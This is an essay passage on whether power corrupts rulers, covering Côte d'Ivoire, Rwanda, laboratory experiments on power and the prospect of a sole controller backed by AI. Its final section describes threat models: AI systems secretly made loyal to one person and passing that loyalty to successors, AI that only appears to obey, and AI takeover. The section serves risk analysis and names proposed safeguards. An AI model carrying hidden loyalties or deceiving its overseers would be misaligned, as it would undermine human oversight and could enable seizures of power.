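Côte d'Ivoire combined concentrated power with broad inclusion for three decades, so concentrated power does not always cause moral contraction. In both countries, treatment of the target group worsened sharply as the ruler's hold on power weakened. If concentrated power were the main danger, the most violent periods should have been the 1970s and 1980s, when the rulers were strongest.

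But a leader can face a serious rival and still have few limits on his power. Bédié inherited a very strong presidency, and no court was willing to strike down his electoral law. He could now lose an election, however, which gave him a reason to exclude his rival's supporters. Straus's work on African elections since the early 1990s fits this explanation. About one election in five involved serious violence, incumbents committed most of it, and the strongest predictor was whether the incumbent was running. The most dangerous arrangement may be a leader who is strong enough to persecute people and afraid of losing office. Independent courts and a professional army would reduce that danger, even though they also disperse power.

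In both countries, export prices also collapsed shortly before competitive politics began, and Rwanda was at war. These events could have increased both competition for power and hostility toward outsiders. Mali's experience suggests that weakening a dictator need not lead to worse treatment of outsiders. A Tuareg rebellion began there in 1990, soldiers overthrew the dictator Moussa Traoré in 1991, and the transitional government signed a peace pact with the rebels in 1992. The army and a militia massacred Tuareg civilians in 1994, but the government kept negotiating.

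### Could anyone have identified the narratives in advance?

Straus's theory needs a way to identify a founding narrative without knowing how the crisis ended. Cunningham found the narratives persuasive in all five cases but was unsure how anyone would recognise one beforehand. By 2002, for example, Côte d'Ivoire had both Houphouët-Boigny's ideal of dialogue and Bédié's *ivoirité*. Houphouët-Boigny's ideal looks like the deeper one because there was no genocide. If there had been a genocide, historians would probably have traced it to *ivoirité* and called the older speeches empty rhetoric.

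Straus's best protection against this is a database of presidential speeches from 1960 to 2005. A speech Houphouët-Boigny gave in 1975 could not have been influenced by the crisis of 2002. But public speeches are a weak measure of whom a government will protect, as Mussolini's praise of Jewish Fascists showed. Michel Micombero's government in Burundi preached national unity and denied that ethnic divisions mattered, yet its army killed at least 100,000 Hutu in 1972.

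Turner's related complaint is that Straus seems to take at face value what members of the elite in Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal told him in interviews. Politicians whose country avoided genocide have an obvious reason to credit its tolerant values, and themselves for upholding them. Straus acknowledges this problem himself.

The comparison also covers only five countries. If narratives had no effect and someone had classified two of the five as exclusionary without knowing the outcomes, the classification would have a one in ten chance of matching the two genocides, since there are ten ways to pick two countries out of five. The real evidence is weaker than that, because Straus knew the outcomes and his early research in Côte d'Ivoire helped produce the hypotheses, so that case cannot serve as an independent test of them. Straus responds that he set out to build a theory, not to test one.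 That is fair, but the theory still needs to be tested on other countries.

Leaders can also rewrite the narrative. Bédié replaced Houphouët-Boigny's within about two years, although he belonged to the same party and was his chosen successor. In 2010 Bédié backed Ouattara, whom he had once excluded, in an alliance named after Houphouët-Boigny. The old ideal evidently still attracted voters, which supports Straus's claim that it lasted, but it did not stop politicians from dropping it when exclusion was more useful.

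The rebels in Darfur never directly threatened the government in Khartoum, but it treated them as a grave danger because they challenged Sudan's Arab and Islamic identity. Ideology helped create the sense of threat there, so threat is partly a mediator of ideology's effect. In Rwanda the danger was real and may have made the ideology more extreme, which would make threat a confounder instead.

### Wealth, numbers and French troops

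Côte d'Ivoire was much richer than Rwanda, so its leaders had more to lose economically. In Rwanda, where farmland was very scarce, a man who killed his neighbour could hope to take the neighbour's fields. Wealth does not explain the whole pattern, though, because Mali was also extremely poor.

The ethnic makeup of the two countries is a stronger rival explanation. Hutu made up about 90% of Rwandans, so a politician could exclude every Tutsi and still claim to represent nearly everyone. No group in Côte d'Ivoire made up more than about a quarter of the population, and Gbagbo's own group, the Bété, made up well under a tenth. He needed allies from other groups, and he would have had to eliminate millions of people, including an army that held half the country.

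The sizes of ethnic groups may also explain the narratives. A president from a minority needs an inclusive story, while one from a large majority can win with an exclusive one. If so, some of the apparent effect of national ideas is due to demography. But in Straus's other cases, demography evidently left leaders a good deal of choice. The rebels in Senegal and Mali came from small minorities, much like the Tutsi, but neither government attempted genocide. In Sudan's first census, only about 39% of people identified as Arab, yet its rulers built an Arab state and committed genocide in its name.

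Foreign troops are harder to dismiss as an explanation for the different outcomes. French soldiers helped keep the Ivorian rebels away from Abidjan in 2002, so Gbagbo's government never had to face the defeat that Rwanda's leaders expected in April 1994. Côte d'Ivoire later had over 11,000 foreign peacekeepers at the peak. Rwanda had about 2,500 when the genocide began, and two weeks later the UN Security Council voted to cut the force to 270. French troops had also helped Habyarimana's army resist the RPF, but they left Rwanda in December 1993.

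The biggest weakness in the comparison is therefore that the two governments did not face equal threats. We cannot know what Gbagbo's government would have done if the rebels had been about to take the capital. Still, foreign troops cannot fully explain why far fewer people were killed in Côte d'Ivoire. Very large numbers of northerners and immigrants lived in Abidjan and across the government-held south, far from the ceasefire line that most peacekeepers were guarding. The security forces and militias could have killed far more of them than they did. Rwanda lost roughly 7% to 11% of its population in three months, while Côte d'Ivoire lost well under 0.1% in a decade of intermittent violence.

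Some of the restraint was local. Allouche and Zadi Zadi (2013), in *The Dynamics of Restraint in Côte d'Ivoire*, studied "islands of peace", communities that stayed calm during outbreaks of violence nearby. They attribute the calm to both local and wider conditions, including formal and informal ways of containing disputes. A national narrative cannot easily explain the difference between calm and violent areas, since both had heard the same presidential speeches.

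### Fear and ideology together

Rwanda's founding narrative was much the same in 1980 as in 1994, so it cannot explain the timing of the genocide. Leader Maynard's theory, in which hardline ideology combines with a crisis, handles timing better. He describes mass killing as a radicalised form of ordinary security policy. The people behind it, whom he calls security hardliners, want to protect their state or group, as most governments do, but their beliefs make civilians look like legitimate targets. He identifies six kinds of belief:

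- the civilians are a threat
- they are guilty of serious crimes
- they have no common identity with the rest of the nation
- killing them is a tough and soldierly duty
- their deaths will bring great benefits in the future
- there is no real alternative

In a crisis, these beliefs become policy if the dominant faction holds them. If that faction has little sympathy for them, Leader Maynard expects it nearly always to choose something less extreme, though not necessarily kind. This account fits Rwanda, where the hardliners' rise in April 1994 mattered more than any change in the official story. It also makes founding narratives less central, since the question of whom the nation includes is only one of the six.

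The theory also doesn't require most people to be fanatics. In an earlier book, *The Order of Genocide*, Straus accepted that elite planning and nationalist ideology partly explained the Rwandan genocide, but as Martin Shaw's 2007 review explains, he thought they could not explain why so many Hutu took part. He interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators, who mostly described fear of the RPF and pressure from other Hutu rather than long-standing hatred. As Leader Maynard's point about non-believers implies, ideology still determined what people were under pressure to do. Frightened villagers killed Tutsi neighbours, rather than fleeing or digging trenches, because the authorities had told them that those neighbours were the enemy.

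Several of the six beliefs were present in Côte d'Ivoire after 2002. Pro-government militias and newspapers portrayed northerners as foreigners and as accomplices of the rebels. But Gbagbo's government never seemed convinced that it had no alternative. It signed a series of peace agreements, and in 2007 it made the rebel leader, Guillaume Soro, prime minister. Houphouët-Boigny's ideal of dialogue may have kept negotiation possible, as Straus would argue, or a stalemate enforced by French troops may have left Gbagbo little choice.

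## Experiments that give people power at random

Houphouët-Boigny and Mussolini both worked for years to reach the top, so nobody can tell how much of their conduct came from having power and how much from being the kind of man who wanted it. Psychologists can avoid this problem by tossing a coin to decide which volunteers get power. If 60 of 200 volunteers are callous, about 30 will end up in each group, even though the experimenter doesn't know who they are. Ambition, upbringing and political beliefs will also be roughly balanced between the groups, so if the powerful then treat others worse, power is the likely reason.

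Small experiments often divide people less evenly. If 12 of 40 volunteers are callous, they will be split 8 to 4 or worse between the two groups about 30% of the time.

Random assignment removes selection, but it does not separate enabling from change through power, since both are effects of having power. Psychologists draw a similar distinction when they debate whether power corrupts people or reveals what they were already like. Sturm and Antonakis (2014), in *Interpersonal Power*, find some support for both views. They write that power usually gives people a sense of entitlement, but that its consequences are not always bad.

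### Leaders who could take their followers' money

Most experiments on power use imaginary situations or trivial stakes. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) used real money in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. They recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about pay, knowing that the people it affected were in the same room. Leaders could keep the default split, give up a little to help their followers, or take money in a way that cost the followers more than the leader gained. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had a fourth option that was much greedier.

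| Estimated chance that a leader took followers' money | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

Bendahan and colleagues ran a longer experiment with 168 leaders over 15 rounds. They first asked everyone what a responsible leader would do, and only about 3% chose taking the money. After five rounds, 72 randomly chosen leaders received two more followers, and after ten rounds they also received the greedier option. Among leaders who had not endorsed taking money, 19% of those with the extra power never took any in the last ten rounds, compared with 47% of those without it.

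This is good evidence that power made people behave worse, whoever they were to begin with. It is much weaker evidence that power changed them, because the extra power also changed the choices on offer. These were the payoffs in points, with 100 points worth $2:

| Choice | Leader receives | Each follower receives |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, default | 100 | 70 |
| One follower, take money | 150 | 10 |
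| Three followers, default | 100 | 70 |
| Three followers, take money | 150 | 50 |
| Three followers, greedier option | 250 | 10 |

With three followers, a leader who took money still gained 50 points, but each follower lost 20 instead of 60. Someone who hates to take a lot from any one person would find taking easier in that case without having become more selfish. The greedier option then tripled the gain to 150. A leader who would break a rule for 150 points but not for 50 would look corrupted, although only the size of the gain had changed. The timing fits this explanation, since the rise in taking after the extra followers arrived was of borderline significance (*p* = .06), whereas the rise after the greedier option was large.

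Bendahan and colleagues interpret the result differently, and their reasoning depends on how guilt works. In their model, a leader who takes an amount *x* gets a benefit of

*L* + *lx* − *g*(*p*) × max(*x* − *n*, 0),

where *L* is the starting payment, *l* is the gain per unit taken, *n* is the most that the social norm allows, and *g* is the guilt per unit beyond it. They assume that guilt falls as power *p* rises. In this model, leaders exceed the norm only if *l* is greater than *g*, so a larger prize can't tempt anyone who resisted a smaller one. More rule-breaking would then have to mean less guilt. But guilt may be more like an entrance fee. A person who feels 100 points' worth of guilt for breaking the norm at all will refuse 50 points and accept 150.

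The personality results are also mixed. Leaders who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire took less money at the start, but extra power increased the amount they took about as much as it did for other leaders. The effect of power was more than twice as large in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. Testosterone was not assigned at random, though, so some other difference between the leaders may explain this result.

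*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) came closer to separating whether power changes how people think from whether it lets them act on what they already want. The study gave a similar task to 445 students, 177 of them leaders, and measured how the leaders reasoned about moral problems. Leaders with more followers relied less on moral principles in their reasoning. Leaders with more options behaved more selfishly, apparently without any such change in reasoning. Having more followers may therefore affect how leaders think, while having more options mostly lets them act on existing desires.

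Some evidence suggests that power also changes personality. Mead and colleagues (2018) found that being in charge raised people's scores on the exploitative, entitled side of narcissism, but only if their testosterone was already high. Participants filled in the questionnaire during the same session, so we don't know whether the entitlement lasted until the next day.

### What people brought with them

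If power reveals character, the same amount of it should make some people kinder and others more selfish. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001) tested this by comparing students who tend to feel responsible for other people's needs with students who keep track of who owes what. In one experiment, each student sat in a professor's chair or the visitor's chair, then divided a set of tasks with another student who had supposedly not arrived yet. In the professor's chair, students who felt responsible for others took on more of the work, while those who kept track of debts left more of it to the other person.

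Sitting in a chair is a very weak form of power, and other experiments with such subtle cues have not replicated well. In Bargh's most famous one, words associated with old age made students walk more slowly. When Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated it in 2012 with automatic timing, the effect disappeared.

In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) found a similar split between people with a strong moral identity, who consider being moral central to who they are, and people with a weak one. They surveyed 173 working adults and ran an experiment with 102 undergraduates. Half the students wrote about a time when they had felt powerful, and the rest wrote about an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a shared pool that would run out if the group took too many. After writing about an ordinary day, students took about 6.5 points whatever their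 moral identity. After writing about power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one took about 5.5.

In that experiment power had almost no effect on average, but it considerably changed how each kind of person behaved. If rulers respond in the same way, it would be better to ask which people power makes worse than whether it makes people worse. But the finding conflicts with the Swiss result, where honesty gave no protection once leaders had more power. The two questionnaires measured different things, so both results could be right. The Swiss result is probably the better guide to rulers, because the leaders had real control over other people's money, faced the temptation repeatedly and earned $59 on average, while the students in the American experiment had only remembered having power.

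### Remembering power and losing sight of others

Galinsky and colleagues (2006) reported that power makes people worse at seeing things from other people's point of view. In one of their experiments, 42 undergraduates wrote about a time when they had power over someone or when someone had power over them. They then read about a colleague who had a terrible meal at a restaurant a friend had recommended and emailed the friend that it was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew this was sarcasm, but the friend did not. Students who had written about having power rated the friend as less likely to find the message sincere than the other students did (3.74 against 4.84 on the rating scale), as if the friend knew what they knew. The difference was 0.77 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 1.41).

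Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated this experiment with 2,969 people across 21 samples in the Many Labs 3 project. The average ratings were 3.75 and 3.80, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations with an interval from −0.04 to 0.10. That rules out anything near the original effect under these conditions. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the 2006 work. Another experiment in the 2006 paper asked people to draw the letter E on their own foreheads. About a third of the high-power group drew it so that it read correctly only to themselves, compared with 12% of the low-power group. This result is widely quoted, but it is weak evidence until someone repeats the experiment on a similar scale.

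Lammers and colleagues have proposed that recalling power affects behaviour only under some conditions, such as when the memory comes to mind easily. This might explain some failures to replicate, but we are unlikely to learn much about dictators from an effect that depends on how easily students remember having power over someone. The failed replication also leaves open whether actually having power for years makes people worse at understanding others.

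*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) is the newest broad summary of the evidence on helping and sharing. It combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people whom experimenters had made to feel more or less powerful. Feeling more powerful had no significant average effect on helping and sharing. How experimenters created the feeling of power made little difference, but the effect did depend on whether other people could see the behaviour and on the type of appeal for help.

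In one of their models, Zhu and colleagues estimated an average effect of −0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.10. The estimated effects had a standard deviation of nearly 0.7, so some experiments found that power made people much more helpful and others found that it made them much less helpful. We would expect this pattern from the experiment on moral identity, since the effects can cancel out on average if power brings out existing differences between people. But inconsistent methods and unreliable small studies would produce the same spread.

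Recent experiments have also found positive effects of power. *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025) reports experiments with 824 people, in which those in powerful roles were more willing than those in high-status roles to help or prevent harm even when doing so would harm their reputation. *Gratitude mediates the effects of power on prosociality* (2025) found, in an experiment with 199 people, that having power made people more grateful and more inclined to return favours. A ruler who returns favours may be generous to supporters but still do nothing for people who have nothing to offer.

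### Dehumanisation and the Stapel fraud

A leader who is greedy for money may still think that the followers' interests matter, so selfishness over money differs from moral contraction. Dehumanisation, the denial of human qualities to other people, is closer to moral contraction. In 2010 The Psychologist, a British magazine, reported on experiments by Joris Lammers and Diederik Stapel which found that power increased dehumanisation. They suggested that seeing others as less human lets powerful people make painful decisions without being overwhelmed by the pain they cause.

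Stapel's involvement makes this research unsafe to rely on. A committee of three Dutch universities found fraud in 55 of his publications, according to Univers' *Levelt* (2012). Retraction Watch's *Diederik Stapel retraction count updated to 57* (2015) had counted 57 retractions by October 2015. *Dutch 'Lord of the Data' Forged Dozens of Studies* (2011) lists the influence of power on moral thinking among his subjects, and reports that investigators held him alone responsible for the fraud. His co-authors were therefore among the people he deceived, and a paper he co-authored may contain honest data that someone else collected. Even so, a finding like this needs support from people who never worked with him. Stapel was not an author of any of the four main papers described above, by Chen, DeCelles, Galinsky and Bendahan and their colleagues.

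There is little independent support. CU Boulder's *More power leads to more dehumanization, says CU-Boulder study* (2013) describes experiments by Gwinn, Judd and Park in which people with unequal power rated one another. The powerful rated the powerless as less human than the powerless rated the powerful. Gwinn cautioned that the gap might exist because people with little power see the powerful as more human, in which case power would not have made anyone more contemptuous.

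Johnson (2023), in a doctoral thesis at McMaster University, used a more direct measure, asking people to rate how evolved or human groups seem. Neither of two studies found any effect of power, but one of them only measured how powerful people already felt and did not assign power at random. Still, given these results and the doubts about Stapel, experiments have not shown that power makes people see others as less than human.

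Experimenters have had more success with exclusionary beliefs. In 1975 Albert Bandura and colleagues put students in charge of punishing mistakes by a group they could not see, using what the students believed were electric shocks. All the students had the same power, but some overheard an assistant call the group an "animalistic, rotten bunch", while others heard praise or nothing. Those who heard the insult chose the strongest shocks. This resembles the comparison between Rwanda and Côte d'Ivoire, except that the descriptions were assigned at random. An experiment that varied both the description and the amount of power could measure their interaction directly, but an ethics committee might be reluctant to approve it.

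### Who applies for power

The 1971 Stanford prison experiment is the most famous attempt to show that power corrupts ordinary people. Philip Zimbardo's team chose 24 young men from about 75 who had answered an advertisement for "a psychological study of prison life", and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners. Several guards became so abusive that the team ended the experiment after six days instead of the planned two weeks.

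Carnahan and McFarland (2007) tested whether the Stanford prison experiment's advertisement had attracted unusual people. They placed two newspaper advertisements on university campuses, identical except that only one contained the words "of prison life". The men who answered that version scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism, Machiavellianism, narcissism and the wish for one group to dominate others, and lower on empathy and altruism.

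Haney and Zimbardo objected in 2009 that the original volunteers had scored in the normal range on personality tests, and that Carnahan and McFarland were underrating the situation. McFarland and Carnahan replied that situations work partly by attracting certain people. Who volunteered may explain why the guards as a group were so cruel, but it cannot explain why they behaved differently from the prisoners, since the roles were assigned at random. Even perfectly random assignment shows only how the roles affected the kind of people who volunteered.

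The Stanford experiment is poor evidence for either side because the experimenters coached the guards on how to treat the prisoners, as the researcher Thibault Le Texier showed from the archives in 2019. Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a prison study with 15 men for the BBC without such coaching. The guards were uncomfortable with their authority, and the prisoners overthrew them.

Outside prisons, there is modest evidence that unpleasant people are more likely to rise to power. Emily Grijalva and colleagues (2015) combined earlier studies and found a correlation of about .16 between narcissism and becoming a leader, which they attributed largely to narcissists being more outgoing. With a correlation of that size, about 55% of people with above-average narcissism would be above average in reaching leadership. For psychopathy, Karen Landay and colleagues (2019) found a correlation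 of only about .07.

Even weak selection for ruthlessness can matter for heads of state, because they have usually been through many rounds of it. Suppose 5% of people are ruthless and each round of promotion is 1.3 times as likely to pick a ruthless person as anyone else. After eight rounds, about 30% of those left would be ruthless. This assumes ruthlessness helps equally at every stage, which may not be true. Cameron Anderson and colleagues (2020) measured students' personalities and followed them up about 14 years later. Selfish, combative people had not gained more power at work than others. Their aggression helped them, but their poor relationships with colleagues offset that advantage.

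However, offices and dictatorships select people differently, because a colonel or revolutionary leader can have alienated colleagues shot, while a manager who alienates colleagues may miss a promotion.

### From an hour in the laboratory to years in office

Nobody in these experiments had power comparable to Stalin's. Even the Stanford guards held it for only six days, supervised by researchers who could stop them at any moment. Most other participants had it for a single session, and many only remembered or imagined having it. If power changes people slowly, over years in which nobody contradicts them, these experiments will miss most of the effect. They may also exaggerate how badly leaders behave, since taking points from anonymous strangers has no lasting consequences. They don't test the claim that secure power improves people, because none of them compared leaders whose position was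 safe with leaders who could lose it.

A lottery for real office would be much better. Ancient Athens filled most of its public offices by lot, and modern citizens' assemblies choose their members in a similar way, but each assembly member is one of perhaps a hundred and has little power alone. Joël Berger and colleagues (2020) compared methods of choosing leaders in the laboratory. Overconfident leaders chosen purely by competition took more for themselves than those chosen by a partly random procedure. If that holds outside the laboratory, random assignment may itself make people behave better, since a leader who owes the job to luck has less reason to feel entitled to it. Experiments that assign power at random would then understate how badly people behave after competing for it.

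Close elections assign real power almost at random. Candidates who narrowly win are probably much like those who narrowly lose, so later differences between them are likely to be effects of holding office. Raymond Fisman and colleagues (2014) used this method in India and found that the wealth of winning politicians grew three to five percentage points a year faster than that of the runners-up. Their data can't show whether office made the winners greedier or just gave them more opportunities.

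Daniel Enemark and colleagues (2016) measured behaviour more directly, by inviting Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or lost an election to play games that tested how willing they were to return a favour. Those who had held office were more willing, which is evidence that real power changes people and not just what they can do without being punished. But reciprocity isn't clearly a virtue in a politician, because honest coalitions and corrupt deals both depend on trading favours.

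Researchers can also study people before and after promotion, although this doesn't remove selection because employers choose whom to promote. Wen-Dong Li and colleagues (2021) found that employees who became leaders grew more conscientious. That trait has more to do with being organised and dependable than with caring about others, so a person can be very conscientious while serving a repressive regime.

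None of these studies of real office measured whether the people in power still cared about those who could do nothing for them. Researchers could measure this fairly cheaply by adapting the Zambian design. Each politician would divide money with a stranger from another ethnic group or with a refugee who had no vote, instead of returning a favour, and researchers would compare narrow winners with narrow losers.

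## What the evidence says about a sole controller backed by AI

Leopold II, Mussolini and Stalin all needed other people to carry out their orders, but a sole controller with obedient AI might not. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how someone could reach that position, even in an established democracy. Forethought is an organisation that studies how advanced AI could change society.

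Even a dictator depends on soldiers who will shoot, officials who will process arrests and workers whose taxes pay for both. The scenario of a sole controller backed by AI assumes systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can run robots in place of soldiers and labourers. A president could demand that military robots put his commands above the law, and get his way because a rival country was building military robots too. The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to him, and those systems could build the same loyalty into later ones. Strikes would achieve little once AI could do the strikers' jobs, and the new ruler could eventually replace even the allies who had helped him. If he controlled the country with the most advanced AI, he might then dominate the rest of the world and stay in power indefinitely.

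All this requires AI that is far more capable than anything that existed in early 2025 and that really obeys the ruler. A ruler whose systems only appeared to obey could soon lose power to them.

### The case for trusting a secure ruler

Some writers on AI expect a sole controller to govern well. They think most cruelty by past rulers came from rivalry, fear, scarcity and bad information, and much less from a wish to hurt people. A king who lost his throne might be tortured to death along with his family, so he had reason to strike first. Russian nobles squeezed their serfs hardest when they were close to bankruptcy. A controller with loyal and honest AI would be safe, rich and well informed. These writers also think most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others, so most people in that position would behave well and become better over decades of reflection.

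If AI could make everyone on Earth wealthy at almost no cost to the ruler, even a slight concern for strangers would be enough for him to do it. One optimist puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90% to 99%, and the chance of a very bad one, such as a sadist gaining permanent control, at 1% to 10%. The writer stresses how uncertain these personal estimates are, and would prefer that nobody build such AI until people understand the risks better.

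Some of the historical evidence fits the idea that secure rulers treat other groups better. Van der Maat found signs of rivalry within the elite before half of the campaigns he studied, and Houphouët-Boigny was most generous to other ethnic groups while French troops protected him. But Mussolini was about as secure as he ever was when he issued the racial laws in 1938. The laboratory experiments did not test this idea.

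Critics doubt that comfort improves people, because much moral growth comes from setbacks that nobody would choose. A ruler who can have any entertainment he likes may never ask his AI to make him wiser. A three-year-old with the same power would be safe, but there is little reason to expect him to ask for the frustrations that turn children into decent adults. The AI would also influence what the ruler came to believe, and could lead him with equal skill to Christianity, Confucianism or a doctrine it had invented. Optimists who expect most people to end up valuing the freedom and wellbeing of others may be assuming that everyone who reflects will come to agree with them.

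### Unequal power without hatred

A more pessimistic view is that a large gap in power is dangerous whatever the ruler feels. One example used to support it is Leopold's rubber regime, but a ruler with robots would not need people to collect rubber. The treatment of Native Americans is a closer parallel, because settlers mostly wanted their land and had little use for their labour. A sole controller might also want the space that other people occupy, or might use his technology to create new beings he liked better.

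The example is a good warning about being unnecessary to more powerful people, but it is weaker evidence about one-man rule, because an elected Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, by 102 votes to 97 in the House of Representatives. Pessimists also point to India, where famines repeatedly killed millions under British rule. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people, and independent India has had nothing on that scale. The economist Amartya Sen credits elections and a free press. Britain had both in 1943, but Bengalis could not vote in British elections, so Parliament did not have to answer to them and did little for them, as the French parliament did little for people in the French Congo.

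Pessimists about a sole controller would rather spread AI among many people, and they expect defences against new weapons to improve along with the weapons. Optimists reply that defences would have to keep up with every kind of weapon, since one vicious person with an unstoppable weapon could kill millions. Both sides would prefer to avoid choosing between one controller and many. History offers little evidence on this disagreement, because no earlier technology let an individual invent new weapons of mass destruction at home.

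### Who would end up in control

Even if most people would rule kindly, the person who seizes the world is unlikely to be typical. Davidson's research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025) argues that people willing to take over are more likely than others to be callous, manipulative and self-obsessed. Some people also hurt others out of revenge or for pleasure. Davidson tentatively concludes that a takeover by AI itself might be less bad. But he concedes that callous people often do harm because they gain something from it, and a ruler who already had everything he wanted would have less to gain.

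One reply is that AI might change who gains power. Taking over a country has usually required years of political manoeuvring, whereas taking over with AI might reward technical foresight. With fewer rounds of political promotion, a much smaller share of those left would be ruthless. In the made-up example, the share is about 30% after eight rounds but about 8% after two.

The final step, seizing control, could cancel that advantage. If ruthless people are five times as likely as others to seize control when they get the chance, their share rises from 8% to about 31%. A head of state would in any case have risen through ordinary politics first. The best hope for a less ruthless controller is someone who gains control without having sought it, for example because a government centralised AI development during a crisis and put him in charge, though he would still have to decide not to give it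 up.

### Fanatics and the death toll since 1800

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay by David Althaus and co-authors, gives most weight to the values of whoever holds power. They define fanaticism as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and a willingness to use any means. They count it as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, all but the First World War and Leopold's Congo. They also sorted all deaths from mass violence since 1800 by regime and by motive.

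| Responsible for the deaths | Deaths | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% |
| Democracies | – | Under 3% |
| Fanatical actors under any regime | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors under any regime | 40 million | 16% |

The same table could also support the view that power matters more, since totalitarian and authoritarian regimes together account for 90% of the deaths and fanatics for 69%. But the categories overlap. Althaus and his co-authors define totalitarianism partly by complete ideological control, and regimes that were both totalitarian and fanatical caused 138 million of the deaths. The figures also exclude governments that killed nobody, so they can't show how much either cause raises the risk.

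The argument for putting values first is that Hitler, Lenin and Mao were fanatics years before they ruled, and built dictatorships because their aims required them. That is true of those three, but the argument leaves out the fanatics who never came to power. Some people also defend this view by pointing out that wars between states were rare from 1990 to 2015, when the United States had far more power than any rival. But American presidents had to answer to voters and courts, so this was not a test of a benevolent ruler without limits. The genocide in Rwanda and the worst of the Congo's wars also happened in those years.

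Their argument about the future is stronger. As technology improves, fewer people die from disease, hunger and mistakes, and more depends on what powerful people want. Optimists accept this, but expect most people to want good things. To test that expectation, Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 1,084 people in six countries. They counted respondents who agreed that we should create hell if it did not exist, chose "forever" for how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved this. All three conditions were met by 11% to 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and by 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

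These figures are rough because the survey averaged about 180 people per country, and ticking a box has no consequences. Many respondents might recoil if they had to give the order. Still, the survey is a reason to think the optimist's range of 1% to 10% for a very bad outcome may be too low. Reflection is also least likely to help with fanatics, because they regard doubt as a sin and would want to make their values permanent.

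### What AI would take away

Past rulers worked under pressures that AI could weaken or remove, and each pressure sometimes protected people and sometimes endangered them.

| Pressure on past rulers | Would AI remove it? | Likely effect on moral contraction |
|---|---|---|
| Need for helpers | Yes, if the AI obeys | More likely under a ruler worse than his helpers, less likely under a better one |
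| Need for labour | Mostly | Less exploitation of people, but more neglect |
| Fear of overthrow | Partly | Fewer massacres of supposed enemies, but also fewer concessions |
| Poor information | Only if the ruler wants the truth | Fewer disasters through ignorance |
| Death and succession | Possibly | Any contraction could last much longer |

Helpers who can refuse an order provide some protection, but it is weak. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion offered to excuse any man who did not want to shoot the Jews of Józefów, in Poland. About a dozen of some 500 men accepted at once. In Rwanda, militias overwhelmed the officials who resisted the genocide.

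Helpers can also be worse than the ruler. Tsar Nicholas I told his State Council in 1842 that serfdom was an evil, but that touching it would do even more harm. He depended on landowners to run the countryside, and noble officers had murdered his father. An army of robots could have let Nicholas free the serfs without relying on the nobles, but it could also have let Hitler do without the police battalion.

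Forethought's proposed safeguards would restore some of this protection. They include training military AI to obey the law, buying it from several suppliers, and making sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

**Labour.** *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, points out that governments have a selfish reason to look after people, because healthy workers are more productive and pay more tax. Automation would remove that reason, but it would also remove the motive behind Leopold's quotas, so it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

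The German army's treatment of Soviet prisoners of war shows what can happen to people whose labour nobody wants. About two million prisoners had died by February 1942, mostly of hunger, disease and exposure. Once the war economy ran short of workers, the authorities began to keep more prisoners alive, though conditions remained terrible.

Oil states are the nearest thing to a peacetime test, since a government with enough oil can pay its bills without taxing anyone's work. Equatorial Guinea's ruling family grew rich while most of the population stayed poor. The rulers of Kuwait and Qatar give their citizens generous benefits, but foreign workers have far fewer rights, and Kuwait has denied citizenship to tens of thousands of people whose families have lived there for generations. How rulers treat people they don't need seems to depend largely on whether they regard those people as their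 own. This evidence is imperfect, because even the richest of these rulers need relatives, soldiers and foreign protectors.

Persecution in Côte d'Ivoire and Rwanda worsened when rulers might lose office, so a secure ruler should have less reason to kill. But fear of overthrow also leads rulers to make concessions. Belgium's parliament passed its labour law after mass strikes, and Stalin's successors restrained the police partly to protect themselves.

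A sole controller might still feel insecure, because he would have good reason to wonder whether his AI was secretly loyal to the engineers who had trained it. More power does not necessarily make a ruler like Stalin less afraid. He denounced two of his oldest colleagues in 1952, when hardly anyone was in a position to remove him.

Stalin's death made possible the release of more than a million prisoners within months. AI might extend a ruler's life, or carry out his wishes after he died. That would prevent succession struggles like the one in Côte d'Ivoire that produced *ivoirité*, but it would also remove the most dependable way for a bad reign to end.

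Suppose a ruler has a 1% chance each year of turning against some group. Over a 20-year reign the risk is about 18%, and over 200 years about 87%. If he also has a 4% chance of relenting in each year of persecution, the group would face persecution about a fifth of the time in the long run. But if he can't relent, because the victims are dead or because he has ordered his AI never to change the policy, the risk approaches certainty over time. The optimists' claim that few people would give up the freedom to change their minds is plausible for most people, but not for fanatics.

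### Bad news and a lack of equals

Bad information killed people on an enormous scale under dictators. In 1959 the Communist Party chief in Ryazan, a region south-east of Moscow, promised to triple meat deliveries. He met the target by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock, which ruined the following year's production. In China, officials reported harvests that did not exist during the Great Leap Forward, and the state took grain that villagers needed to survive. An honest AI that could count cattle and sacks of grain would have exposed both frauds.

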